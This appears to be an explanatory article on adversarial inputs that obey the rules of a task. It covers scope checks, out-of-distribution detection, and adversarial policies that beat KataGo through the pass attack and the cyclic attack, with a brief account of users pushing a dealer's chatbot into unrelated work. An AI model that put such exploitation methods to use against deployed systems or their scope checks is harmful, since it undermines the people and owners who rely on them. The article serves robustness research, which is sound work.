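# Adversarial inputs that obey the rules of the task: attacks on superhuman Go programs and the limits of scope checking

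## Go programs, generated training data and scope checks

A specialist model is an AI model trained for one fixed task, such as playing Go or adding numbers. Because the task is narrow, people can often specify exactly which inputs follow its rules. These legal inputs are the positions that legal moves can reach in Go, or two numbers and a plus sign in addition. Specialist models can be extremely accurate on the legal inputs they usually receive, but some still fail badly on legal inputs that an opponent has chosen to make them fail. The best-studied case is KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player, which loses to weak opponents who make only legal moves.

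### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, which has 361 intersections, or points. Black starts. On each turn a player places one stone of their own color on an empty point or passes. Stones never move once placed, and they leave the board only when captured.

Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group (diagonal contact does not count). The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, while one in the corner has two. When an enemy stone fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, whatever its size. Joining two groups can therefore rescue the weaker one, but it also puts more stones at risk of being captured together.

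After placing a stone, a player removes any enemy groups without liberties before checking their own. A player may therefore place a stone on a point where it would have no liberties, as long as it captures something. If it captures nothing, the move is suicide, which most rule sets forbid.

This order of events makes some groups impossible to capture. If White surrounds a black group that encloses a single empty point, called an eye, White can fill the group's outside liberties one by one and then capture it by playing into the eye, its last liberty. If the group has two separate eyes, a white stone in either one has no liberties of its own and captures nothing, because the other eye is still open, and White cannot fill both in one turn. Players call such a group alive. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is normally dead, even while its stones are still on the board, although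 two opposing groups can be locked together so that neither side can attack without losing its own stones. Strong players usually leave dead stones where they are, since capturing them wastes a move. Other groups are unsettled and live or die depending on who plays there first, so misjudging a large one can lose the game.

The rules also forbid repetition. Otherwise, two players could take turns capturing a single stone on the same spot forever. The simplest version forbids a play that recreates the position left by the player's own previous move, and stricter versions forbid recreating any earlier position. A player who wants to recapture must first play elsewhere, ideally making a threat that the opponent has to answer. The recapture is then legal because the position has changed.

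A game of Go ends after two passes in a row. Under area scoring, a player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that only their stones surround. White also receives a fixed bonus, often 7.5 points, for moving second. People normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp–Taylor rules, a compact rule set common in computer Go, have no such step, so every stone left on the board counts. A dead stone inside enemy territory still scores for its owner, and it stops the enemy from scoring the empty area around it. A player who passes too early can therefore lose a game they were winning.

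When Go players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones, usually one for each rank of difference up to a limit of nine. The number of handicap stones is therefore also a rough measure of the difference in strength between two players.

### How KataGo learns and chooses its moves

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a program similar to AlphaZero that needed much less computation to train. AlphaZero, developed by DeepMind, had reached superhuman strength in Go without studying human games. The first version of KataGo also began with random play and learned only from games against itself, a method known as self-play.

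The core of the program is a neural network that takes in a board position. Its policy head gives each possible next move a probability, which is higher for moves that look promising. Its value head estimates the chance of winning. The network also has other outputs that help it learn faster, such as a forecast of who will own each point at the end of the game.

To pick a move, KataGo combines the two heads in a tree search. The search consists of many short runs, called playouts. Each playout starts at the current position and walks down the tree of continuations examined so far. At every step it takes the move $c$ with the highest value of

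$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions examined beyond $c$, $P(c)$ is the policy head's probability for $c$, and $N(c)$ is the number of playouts that have gone through $c$. The sum is of these counts over all the moves available at that point. When the walk reaches a position that isn't in the tree, the program adds it, evaluates it with the network, and updates the averages along the path.

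As an invented example, suppose a position has had 100 playouts. Move A has received 80 of them and has an average evaluation of 0.55 and a policy probability of 0.6. Move B has received only 2 and has an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.05. A scores about 0.63 and B about 0.68, so the next playout goes to B. If B's average stays at 0.50, A will have the higher score again after two more playouts of B. The search therefore tries neglected moves occasionally but uses most of its playouts on moves with good evaluations. Because everything in the formula except the counts comes from the network, search can correct one of the network's misjudgments only by reaching positions that the network judges more accurately.

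The program's number of visits is the number of positions it examines before each move, and more visits mean stronger play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated that the best KataGo network of the time was comparable to a top-100 European player without search, and already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits.

Search also supplies the lessons for training. For each recorded position, Wu trained the policy head to match the way in which the search had divided its playouts among the moves, after pruning the ones added purely for exploration. The value head learned to predict who went on to win. In symbols, training reduces

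$$L = -1.5\,\log w \;-\; \sum_m s(m)\,\log P(m) \;+\; \text{a penalty on large weights}$$

where $w$ is the probability that the value head gave to the result that actually came about (win or loss), $s(m)$ is the share of the search's playouts that went to move $m$, and $P(m)$ is the policy head's probability for that move. Extra terms cover the additional outputs. Since the search usually finds better moves than the policy head would alone, imitating the search improves the network, and a better network makes the next search stronger. During training, random noise makes up a quarter of the policy probabilities at the root of the tree, so that moves the network underrates sometimes get a trial. A new version of the network took over only if it won at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one.

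KataGo's main training run lasted 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games, which yielded about 241 million training samples. The games used slightly modified Tromp–Taylor rules, with random variation in the rules on repetition, suicide and White's bonus, and some were played on smaller boards. The training positions came from KataGo's own play, with some noise. Later networks have had far more training: Wang and colleagues estimate over 15,000 processor-days, compared with roughly 500 for this run.

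### Specialist models and data generators

Self-play is a data generator, a program that produces training inputs by known rules. One can either calculate the probability of each input or sample from the distribution. KataGo's generator is hard to reason about because it changes whenever the network improves. Other specialist models learn from fixed generators, which makes it easier to see what their training covered.

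Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) from scratch on addition and subtraction problems written out digit by digit. The networks had two or three layers and a vocabulary of only the ten digits and a few arithmetic signs. If a generator draws two five-digit numbers at random, allowing leading zeros, there are ten billion possible problems, all equally likely. A training run used between one and four million problems, with a fresh batch at every step. Training therefore covered at most about 0.04 percent of the possible five-digit problems, so the networks could not have memorized the answers. Even so, 29 of the 46 models, which covered both operations and various lengths of number, got fewer than 10 questions wrong in a test of one million.

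Early models trained on purely random sums failed on long carries, as in 55555 + 44446, where a 1 carried out of the last column runs all the way to the front. Such cases are rare in random data. Among ten-digit problems, the class with the longest carries appears about three times in ten thousand. Because Quirke and colleagues knew which cases were hard, they were able to rewrite the generator so that 60 percent of the training data came from those cases, for instance by altering digits so that more columns add up to 9, which lets a carry pass through.

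Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained language models on chess games written as bare lists of moves, such as e2e4 for a piece going from square e2 to square e4. One series of models learned only from random legal games, with training sets of 500,000, 2 million or 10 million games. Here too one can calculate how likely a given input is. White has 20 legal first moves and Black has 20 replies, so a generator that picks evenly among legal moves produces any particular opening pair with probability 1 in 400. Multiplying by the probability of each later move gives the probability of a longer sequence.

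In chess, a short program can list every legal next move after any legal sequence of moves, so it can check whether a model's move is legal. On ordinary test games, models trained on 10 million random games, or on 8 to 16 million games played by chess engines or people, produced legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time. Models trained on 500,000 games did so about 95 to 97 percent of the time.

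Such models may appeal for their safety as well as their accuracy. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) suggests that narrow systems may pose fewer risks than general ones because they may lack dangerous capabilities and it may be easier to understand their inner workings or verify their properties. The paper presents these as reasons for interest, not results, and one of its experiments is evidence against training every narrow model on narrow data alone. Of 40 networks trained only to decide whether a set of 16 bits held an odd or even number of ones, none learned the task within two billion examples. When the training data also included four easier tasks, each covering 4 of the 16 bits, 27 of 40 networks succeeded. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad body of text.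 Still, some narrow skills may be impractical to learn without broader training. The alternative for those skills is to take a broader model and restrict what it will respond to.

### Scope checks

A scope check screens inputs before they reach a model. It accepts those it classifies as the kind the model was trained for and refuses the rest. When it refuses an input, the system abstains, either by giving no answer or by passing the input to a person or another system.

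Scope checks are familiar from chatbots. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model deployed for a specific purpose should respond only to queries that fit that purpose and reject all others. In their example, a system accepts a question about the sentiment of a movie review but declines to summarize a news article, a kind of request it has been told to reject. It also declines to write a recipe for a BLT sandwich, which is unlike anything on its accept or reject list. The recipe is the harder case because nobody can list in advance everything users will ask for.

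The gate can be much more precise for the specialists above. For a five-digit adder, it could be a few lines of code that look for five digits, a plus sign and five more digits. For the chess models, it could replay the moves and confirm that each was legal. Such a check makes no mistakes about the rules, whereas deciding whether an English sentence is "about movie reviews" always involves some judgment.

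People hope for two things from scope checks. One is that they will make a model reliable. If the model is accurate on the kind of input it was trained for, and the check rejects everything else, then the answers it gives should be dependable. An adder that makes fewer than 10 errors in a million makes this seem reasonable.

The other hope is containment, which means that nobody can use the model for anything outside its task. *Scoping LLMs* (Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure of containment at a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, whose customer chatbot was built on a general language model. People easily got around its instructions and had it do unrelated work, such as writing Python scripts, at the dealer's expense. Organizations that deploy such models also face contractual and regulatory limits, and Delcourt and colleagues argue that keeping a general model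 within them takes far stricter enforcement than written instructions now provide. A specialist model is easier to contain. A network that can output only digits and arithmetic signs, for example, cannot write a Python script even without a scope check.

A system can stay within its intended scope and still be unreliable. A Go program that blunders away a won game has done nothing outside Go, and its owner may have no reason to worry about misuse, but it has failed anyone who was counting on it to win.

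Go is a favorable case for testing whether scope checks can make a program reliable, because software can decide exactly whether a move is legal and the program being checked plays better than any human. Wang and colleagues nonetheless trained opponents that beat it using only legal moves. Their result raises the question of whether we can trust a program's answer just because the input follows every rule of the task.

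## What it can mean for an input to be valid

"Valid" can mean that an input fits the format the model reads, follows the rules of the task, or resembles the training data. Each meaning covers a different set of inputs. A scope check could enforce any of them, but none of these sets is the same as the set of inputs the model gets right.

### Format, rules and reachable positions

The largest set contains everything the input format can encode. In Wu's version of KataGo, the network reads 18 yes-or-no values for each point of the board, plus ten numbers that describe the game as a whole. The values record, for example, the color of a stone, whether its group has one, two or three liberties, and where the last five moves were. A full-size board has 6,498 of these values, which allow about $10^{1956}$ possible settings. Nearly all of these settings are nonsense. For example, some put a black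 and a white stone on the same point. In normal use, KataGo calculates the values from a real game, so such settings never occur.

The rules of Go exclude most arrangements of stones on the board. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, which gives about $1.7 \times 10^{172}$ arrangements, but a legal position cannot contain a group without liberties. Tromp, in *The Number of Legal Go Positions*, calculated the exact number of legal positions, which is about $2.1 \times 10^{170}$, or 1.2 percent of the total. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) explains the method, which counts the positions without listing them.

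A position can look legal and still be impossible to reach from the start of a game. In chess, White's bishops begin behind a row of pawns, and pawns never move backward. If all eight white pawns are on their starting squares, a white bishop cannot be in the middle of the board, even though each piece is on a square it could occupy in another position.

In Go, any legal arrangement of stones can be reached through legal play. Dusk Eagle, in *Possible # of legal positions*, a thread on a Go forum, points out that Black can place all the black stones while White passes, and then White can place all the white stones while Black passes. Nothing gets captured, because an unfinished group always touches either a point that stays empty in the final position or a point that one of its own missing stones will fill, so it always has a liberty.

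Nobody would play like this. KataGo's network also receives the last five moves, so two boards with the same stones but different recent moves are different inputs.

### What self-play can produce

The support of a data generator is the set of inputs it gives a probability above zero. For an adder trained on random five-digit problems, the support contains every five-digit addition problem. For KataGo, the support depends on how much randomness self-play includes.

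KataGo picks its move from the playouts that remain after pruning, so it cannot play a legal move that has none left, even with noise in its search.

The openings are much less restricted. As Wu explains, KataGo plays the first moves of each self-play game by drawing them straight from the policy head, without any search. The policy head calculates its probabilities with exponentials, so apart from rounding in the computer, every legal move gets a probability above zero. The number of these moves is also random. It follows an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit, with a mean of about 14 moves on a full board. The chance that the random opening lasts for 200 moves is

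$$e^{-200/14.44} \approx 10^{-6}$$

or about one in a million. An opening can therefore follow almost any legal sequence of moves, and the next full search can turn the resulting position into a training sample.

Wu added variety in other ways too. In 2.5 percent of positions, KataGo branches off to try an alternative move, and one in twenty of these moves is chosen uniformly at random from all legal moves. Early in 5 percent of games, it also considers 3 to 10 random moves and plays the one the network rates highest. Wu wanted to train the network on some positions that strong players would never produce, partly so that it could analyze amateur games.

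A few legal inputs lie outside the support. Wu's main run used no boards smaller than 9 by 9 or larger than 19 by 19. After a certain number of passes in a row, the program could not play inside territory that was safe against any sequence of enemy moves. But on a standard board with the usual rules, nearly every legal position is in the support, so a scope check that tested only for support would accept almost everything that a legality check accepts.

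An input in the support can still be extremely unlikely. Suppose that Black plays 100 strange moves, each with a policy probability of 1 in 1,000, and White plays 100 natural ones, each with a probability of 1 in 2. The chance that a random opening follows this whole game is about $10^{-336}$. In practice, the network would never see it, even over millions of self-play games.

A stricter check could require each input to have at least some minimum probability $\tau$. Since the probabilities of all inputs add up to 1, at most $1/\tau$ inputs can pass. With a threshold of one in a trillion, the check would accept at most a trillion of the $2.1 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions. It would also reject most ordinary games, because even a sequence of 200 natural moves, each with a probability of 1 in 2, has a probability of only about $10^{-60}$. A workable threshold would have to apply to kinds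 of position instead of single positions, and someone would have to define those kinds.

One such kind is the ring-shaped group, which the cyclic attack exploits. These groups are normally very rare, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website for Wang and colleagues' work. Developers can make a rare kind of position more common in training while barely changing the support. Wang and colleagues report that since December 2022, KataGo's official training has started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack is already under way.

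An earlier set of networks, released as KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, took a similar approach. Between 5 and 10 percent of their training used positions from human games and other outside sources, either to start a game or to point the search toward an unexpected good move. The release notes describe some of these positions as "well outside the normal distribution" of games that begin on an empty board. One aim was to improve the networks' play in the "flying dagger," an extremely complicated corner opening. The extra material may have made the new networks slightly weaker in games against other versions of KataGo.

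Anyone designing a check based on likelihood would also have to specify which version of the generator to use, because the generator changes. The KataGo project began using a new large model for self-play in April 2026 and has announced on its training site that it will later switch to transformers.

### The competence set

The competence set, $C$, contains the inputs on which the model's answer meets a stated standard. For an adder, the standard could be giving the exact sum. For a Go program, it could be choosing a move that does not turn a winning position into a losing one.

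Let $A$ be the set of inputs that a scope check accepts. All the answers that get through meet the standard if, and only if,

$$A \subseteq C$$

which means that every accepted input is also in the competence set. If even one accepted input lies outside $C$, an opponent who finds it can use it, no matter how rarely it would come up by chance.

The sets described so far are nested. Likely inputs belong to the support, the support belongs to the reachable inputs, and so on out to everything the format can encode. $C$ has no fixed place in this nesting, because the other sets' definitions don't depend on whether the model is right. If someone replaced an adder's trained weights with random numbers, the format, the rules, the data generator and the probability of every problem would stay the same, but the network would get almost every sum wrong and $C$ would shrink to nearly nothing. So no definition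 of a legal or likely input can guarantee a right answer.

Changing KataGo's weights would also change which positions are likely. But a position becomes likely because the network tends to play toward it, whether or not the network evaluates it correctly.

An input's likelihood does not have to match its difficulty, either. If a generator draws all five-digit addition problems with equal probability, 55555 + 44446 is as likely as 12345 + 11111. Any probability threshold accepts both or rejects both, even if the network fails on problems with long carries, like the first.

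Networks that play by the same rules can have very different competence sets. KataGo's *Extra Networks* offers one that was trained for months more on only 9-by-9 boards, including large trees of positions that the main networks had seriously misjudged. It is probably among the strongest KataGo networks for that size. Its developers warn against expecting it to play well on other sizes, because it will have lost the ability to evaluate them.

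Further training can also bring a particular position into the competence set, or at least closer to it. *Updates and a New Run*, published by Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked on KataGo, discusses problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many people consider this problem the hardest ever composed for Go. Its huge, finely balanced fights and odd shapes were too hard for every program that the developers knew of, including KataGo after its 19-day run.

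They then trained KataGo on this problem for a week. About 70 percent of the self-play games started from the problem or one of its variations, and the rest were ordinary games. By the end, KataGo found most of the surprising moves that people had discovered and suggested three new ones. In the best known human line, Black won by 3 points, whereas in KataGo's line White won by 1 or 2. The developers called its understanding strong but imperfect, since some of its estimates changed a lot when they played the moves out.

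Neither result is certain, because nobody has solved the problem. The same difficulty applies to Go as a whole, since listing every position in $C$ would require knowing the result of perfect play from each one. People can still find individual positions outside $C$, for example by checking a move with a much deeper search or by going on to win the game.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Much of the research on refusing inputs tries to detect those that are out of distribution, meaning that they do not come from the same distribution as the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target. They define the scope of a model $f$ as

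$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer to the input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ is the right answer. This is the competence set with exact correctness as the standard. An ideal check would refuse everything outside $D_f$ and nothing else.

A check for unfamiliar inputs may refuse an input that the model would have handled correctly, which makes the system less useful, or accept a familiar-looking input that the model gets wrong, which makes the system less safe.

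To see how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. They paired each of three standard image sets with nine sets meant to be out of distribution. Some of these showed new kinds of object, others contained blurred, pixelated or unusually bright images, and the rest came from adversarial attacks. The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could work out exactly what a perfect detector would accept. They tried each pairing with two neural networks.

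The perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most of the tests with new kinds of object, which were the easiest case. It missed more when the images were distorted or came from attacks, and it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

These percentages depend on what share of the images are unfamiliar. If all the images came from the original distribution, a perfect detector would refuse none of them and would miss every error. An opponent in Go can create much the same situation, because almost any position reached by legal play is in distribution if "in distribution" means "in the support."

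A model can even fail on its own training data. One of the networks in the study misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving such images out when building a check helped. With one simple method, doing so raised the average share of errors that the check caught from 75 to 77 percent and hardly changed how often its refusals were justified.

They also object that "out of distribution" has no clear boundary for images. As they brightened a set of test images step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, 55.2 and then 37.9 percent, with no clear point at which the images left the original distribution. Knowing the data generator solves this problem because its support is exactly defined, but it doesn't prevent errors on inputs inside that support.

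Researchers working on automatic aircraft landing have taken up the distinction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) relaxes the standard from correct answers to acceptably accurate ones and calls out-of-distribution detection "at best, a rough proxy for actual model errors." *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead proposes a check inside the network, which discards a prediction if the network has not detected the image features that its output normally relies on. This could catch a confident but unsupported answer to an image that looks normal. The evidence is still indirect, since a network could detect the right features and use them badly.

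### Hard cases

A valid adversarial input should be one that the system is supposed to handle, that has a definite right answer, and that the model gets wrong. Some inputs that people call adversarial do not meet all three conditions.

The best-known attacks on image classifiers make tiny changes to a picture's pixels so that the classifier confidently gives the wrong label. Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that such attacks produce images outside the data distribution. They built an image generator that makes this easy to check. It draws a triangle on top of a rectangle and blurs the picture slightly. A slim rectangle usually makes a rocket and a wide one a house. The rectangle's width and height and the triangle's height determine the whole picture.

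No choice of these three numbers produces a picture with speckled pixels. If the system only has to handle pictures from this generator, a speckled picture is not a valid adversarial input, and an exact check could reject it. Validity is less clear for photographs, because cameras add noise and nobody has a program that defines which arrays of pixels are photographs. In Go, an attacker can obey all the rules, so an exact check for rule violations would not stop the attack.

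Booth and colleagues also added circles to their pictures. The original generator never drew circles, so these pictures were outside its support, but the classifier's accuracy on clear houses and rockets stayed the same.

Some of the generator's own pictures have no definite right answer. The generator chooses a house or a rocket with equal probability, then draws the measurements from overlapping ranges. A picture with a triangle 9 units high on a rectangle about 18 units wide is equally likely to be either. If the standard is to name the correct object, no classifier can expect to meet it more than half the time on such pictures, so a wrong label does not reveal a flaw in the model. A classifier that answers "50 percent" does meet the standard of giving the right probability, and under that standard the picture belongs in $C$.

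Go positions often have several equally good moves, and a program that picks any of them has played correctly. An attack therefore has to make the program choose a move that is clearly worse, not just different.

An absurd position, however, can be a valid test. The rules of chess permit a game in which all eight white pawns have become queens, though serious players would hardly ever get there. If a model is supposed to continue any legal game, it fails if it suggests an illegal move in this one. Whether the position is unusual depends on the training data. The random legal games on which Balogh and Jelasity trained chess models contained many odd positions, whereas the human games used to train other models contained few. An owner who wants to cover only sensible games has to define "sensible," because the rules of chess do not.

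*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents the most difficult case. The researchers took positions from 99 recorded Go games and added one or two stones that should have made no difference. Each stone had to be inside territory that one player already held, and a stronger version of KataGo, with 800 visits, had to evaluate playing it as worth about as much as passing. The researchers then looked for positions where the program under test chose a good move before the change and a losing one after it.

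In one example, KataGo was playing Black with 50 visits and could have captured a large white group. After the researchers added two irrelevant stones near the edge, KataGo saved four of its own stones instead and gave up far more territory. Without search, KataGo made a mistake that cut its estimated chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points in 92 percent of the games. With 50 visits, it did so in 68 percent of the 19 games tested.

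The mistakes were often obvious to people. Three amateur players looked at a random sample of 100 cases and, in 90 percent of them, quickly saw that the added stones were pointless. They recognized as mistakes all of the losing moves made by a network without search, and 70 percent of those made by programs that searched.

All the added moves are legal, and the resulting positions could almost certainly arise in self-play. But the extra moves come at the end of the game record, and one of them is KataGo's. Wang and colleagues object that the record therefore implies KataGo chose a seemingly poor move on its previous turn. An attacker who could control KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Adding just one stone has the same problem, because KataGo must then either play the pointless stone itself or pass to keep the turns in order.

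The recent history affects how often the attacks succeed. Lan and colleagues averaged the network's move probabilities over two versions of the record, each with a different last move. Without search, this lowered the success rate of the one-stone attack from 84 to 58 percent and that of the two-stone attack from 100 to 89 percent.

Whether these positions are valid adversarial inputs depends on what KataGo is for. In a match, each side controls only its own moves, so an opponent can't choose KataGo's half of the sequence. But many people use KataGo to analyze games between humans, who often make pointless moves. A program that analyzes any legal game should handle these positions, so they are valid inputs for that purpose.

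Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a Go program into the positions they found. Wang and colleagues solved this problem by training opponents that make their own legal moves while KataGo chooses its replies.

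## How legal play defeats KataGo

In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the attacker makes only legal moves. Its advantage is gray-box access to the victim, meaning it can run the victim's neural network on any position and read the output but cannot see its weights. The victim is frozen, so it never learns from its losses. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this level of access.

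Beating KataGo would not by itself prove that it has a weakness of this kind, because a copy trained for another year, or allowed to search for longer, could beat the original by playing better Go. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computation their attacks needed. They also looked for a pattern that better play in general cannot explain, in which the attacker beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the attacker.

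Gleave and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2020, against simulated robots that performed below human level. Timbers and colleagues (2022) used a similar method against a private copy of AlphaZero, winning 90 percent of games when the copy played without search and 65 percent when it used 800 visits. That copy has no record against human players, and Wang and colleagues estimate its strength at anywhere from roughly the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman. They chose KataGo partly because it was clearly superhuman.

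### Training an opponent for one victim

An adversarial policy, or adversary, is a player trained to beat one particular victim by ordinary legal play. Wang and colleagues trained theirs much as KataGo was trained, except that it played against the frozen victim instead of itself. The adversary learned only from positions where it was to move, because learning from the victim's turns would have taught it to play like KataGo.

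The adversary's network started from random weights. Gray-box access rules out copying the victim's weights, and a random start encourages the adversary to try strategies that a good player would dismiss. The network was small, with 6 blocks of layers against 40 in the strongest victim, and each evaluation took about a fiftieth as much computation. The adversary lost nearly every game at first, but it could still learn from those losses because its network, like KataGo's, learned to predict who would own each point.

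The main change was to the search. When KataGo looks ahead, it uses the same formula to choose its opponent's moves as its own. The adversary's search uses that formula only on the adversary's turns. On the victim's turns, it runs the victim's network and samples a reply from the probabilities given by the victim's policy head.

As an invented example, suppose that the adversary can set a trap. One reply refutes it and wins the game for the victim, and every other reply loses. In an ordinary search, once a few playouts have found the refutation, more and more of them go to it, and the trap's average evaluation falls toward 0. Now suppose that the victim's policy head gives the refutation a probability of only 2 percent. The adversary's search then follows it in about 2 playouts out of 100, and the trap's evaluation stays near

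$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 0 = 0.98$$

The adversary sets the trap. Against a player who would see the refutation, the same move would be a blunder.

This method predicts the replies of a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates one that searches. A more exact version runs the victim's whole search at each of its turns. That multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so Wang and colleagues mostly used the first method, even against victims that searched heavily.

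The researchers also arranged the victims in a curriculum from weak to strong. The KataGo project publishes networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could begin with an early one and move on each time its win rate passed a threshold. Once it reached the strongest network, they could raise the number of visits step by step.

### The pass attack

Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary against a series of six KataGo networks, all playing without search. The adversary used 600 visits per move and won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest network of the time. Training it took about 20 processor-days, or 0.13 percent of the estimated computation used to train that network.

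In a typical game, the adversary takes territory in one corner and leaves stones scattered across the rest of the board, where KataGo is much stronger. Most Go players would call the scattered stones dead. KataGo passes, then the adversary passes, which ends the game. Because the Tromp–Taylor rules leave dead stones on the board, KataGo scores nothing for the empty areas those stones touch, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

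In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed in this way in 247 and lost them all. It won the other three. After KataGo's last stone, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent, and on average its network predicted a win by about 135 points. Because it passed early, it lost by an average of 86 points. The adversary's network had learned to forecast these games well, estimating the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6 percent when it won 98.8 percent of them.

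Even cruder opponents could exploit this weakness. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plays random moves around the edge of the board and passes whenever that would win. It won 45 percent of its games against the strongest network when KataGo played Black without search. An older network, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, lost every game to a program that picked uniformly at random from all legal moves.

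A small amount of search stopped the attack. The adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent when KataGo used 8 visits. When the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, it won 88 percent of games at 8 visits, but only 8 percent at 16 visits and none at 32 or more.

### The objection about scoring

Some critics thought that the pass attack exploited a computer scoring rule and revealed nothing about KataGo's understanding of Go. Under human scoring, the scattered stones would be removed as dead, and KataGo would win easily. On this view, KataGo passed because it had learned or been configured to behave like a courteous human player, who passes once the game is clearly over.

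Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. KataGo has optional settings that make it pass more like a human, but the researchers had switched them off. The network also receives the current rules as input, so it had the information it needed to play correctly. Its training games used many combinations of rules, and none was more common than the modified Tromp–Taylor rules in these tests. Wu estimated that those rules made up a few percent of the training data, or as much as 10 to 20 percent counting slight variants. The modified rules even automatically remove dead stones inside territory that is safe against any sequence of enemy moves.

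The reply is convincing that KataGo made a mistake. KataGo was winning and could have gone on to capture the scattered stones, but it played a move that lost. Still, someone who uses KataGo only under human scoring has little reason to worry about this attack, and hardly anyone who wants strong play runs the program without search.

To find out whether KataGo had other weaknesses, Wang and colleagues wrote a patch that stopped it from passing early. The patched KataGo could pass only when every remaining legal move was inside its own completely safe territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, as the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither used search.

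The patch created a new weakness. When two opposing groups are locked together, the right move is sometimes to pass, but the patched KataGo had to play and lost stones. One adversary, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up these positions repeatedly. It beat the patched version but lost to the original.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary from random weights against the patched KataGo. It first played eleven networks without search, starting with a small early one. It then played the strongest network, whose search was increased from 2 visits to 131,072. The trained adversary wins by capturing a large ring-shaped group, and its attack does not depend on passing or on the treatment of dead stones.

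An expert player on the team annotated a game in which the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. The adversary opened poorly. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent, and a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead. Elsewhere, the adversary mostly played close to the edge, on the second and third lines, which left KataGo in control of the center. The annotator suspects that this helped the adversary later, because a player who is strong in an area can usually ignore a few enemy moves there safely.

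From move 74, the adversary used its apparently dead stones to start encircling KataGo's. KataGo had been closing in around this group, and over the next hundred moves or so its stones joined into a ring, while the adversary surrounded the ring from the outside. A group inside a ring is dead only if the ring survives, and this ring was running out of ways to connect to other black stones or make two eyes.

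KataGo could have rescued the group with a simple move at any point before move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. The annotator thinks that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found such a move, but KataGo played elsewhere. The adversary's move 189 made the capture unavoidable, and KataGo had no chance to recover in the remaining 109 moves.

In games like this, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

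Even very long searches did not reliably save KataGo. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Unpatched | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
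| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The results for the unpatched version rule out the patch as the cause of the weakness. The last two figures are much less precise than the others. Each match had only 50 games, so chance alone could explain the difference between 82 and 72 percent.

When the attack failed, the adversary usually lost heavily because it had given up most of the board to set the trap. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists ten sample games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary also needs enough room to make a ring, and it won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, whereas the pass attack worked on every size tested, down to 7 by 7.

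Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 processor-days, or 14 percent of the estimated computation used to train KataGo, and fewer than 2 percent as many games. Most of the adversary's training computation went to KataGo's long searches in the later stages of the curriculum. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's computation, won 94 percent of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

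Early in training, the adversary beat weak networks, but the team's expert could not identify a strategy behind its wins. Later it learned to draw KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that KataGo could have captured. That version beat the strongest network when it played without search but almost never when it searched with 4,096 visits. The ring became the adversary's main method about halfway through training. The adversary began to win consistently against long searches only near the end, after it learned to set traps that took more moves to close.

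### What more search can fix

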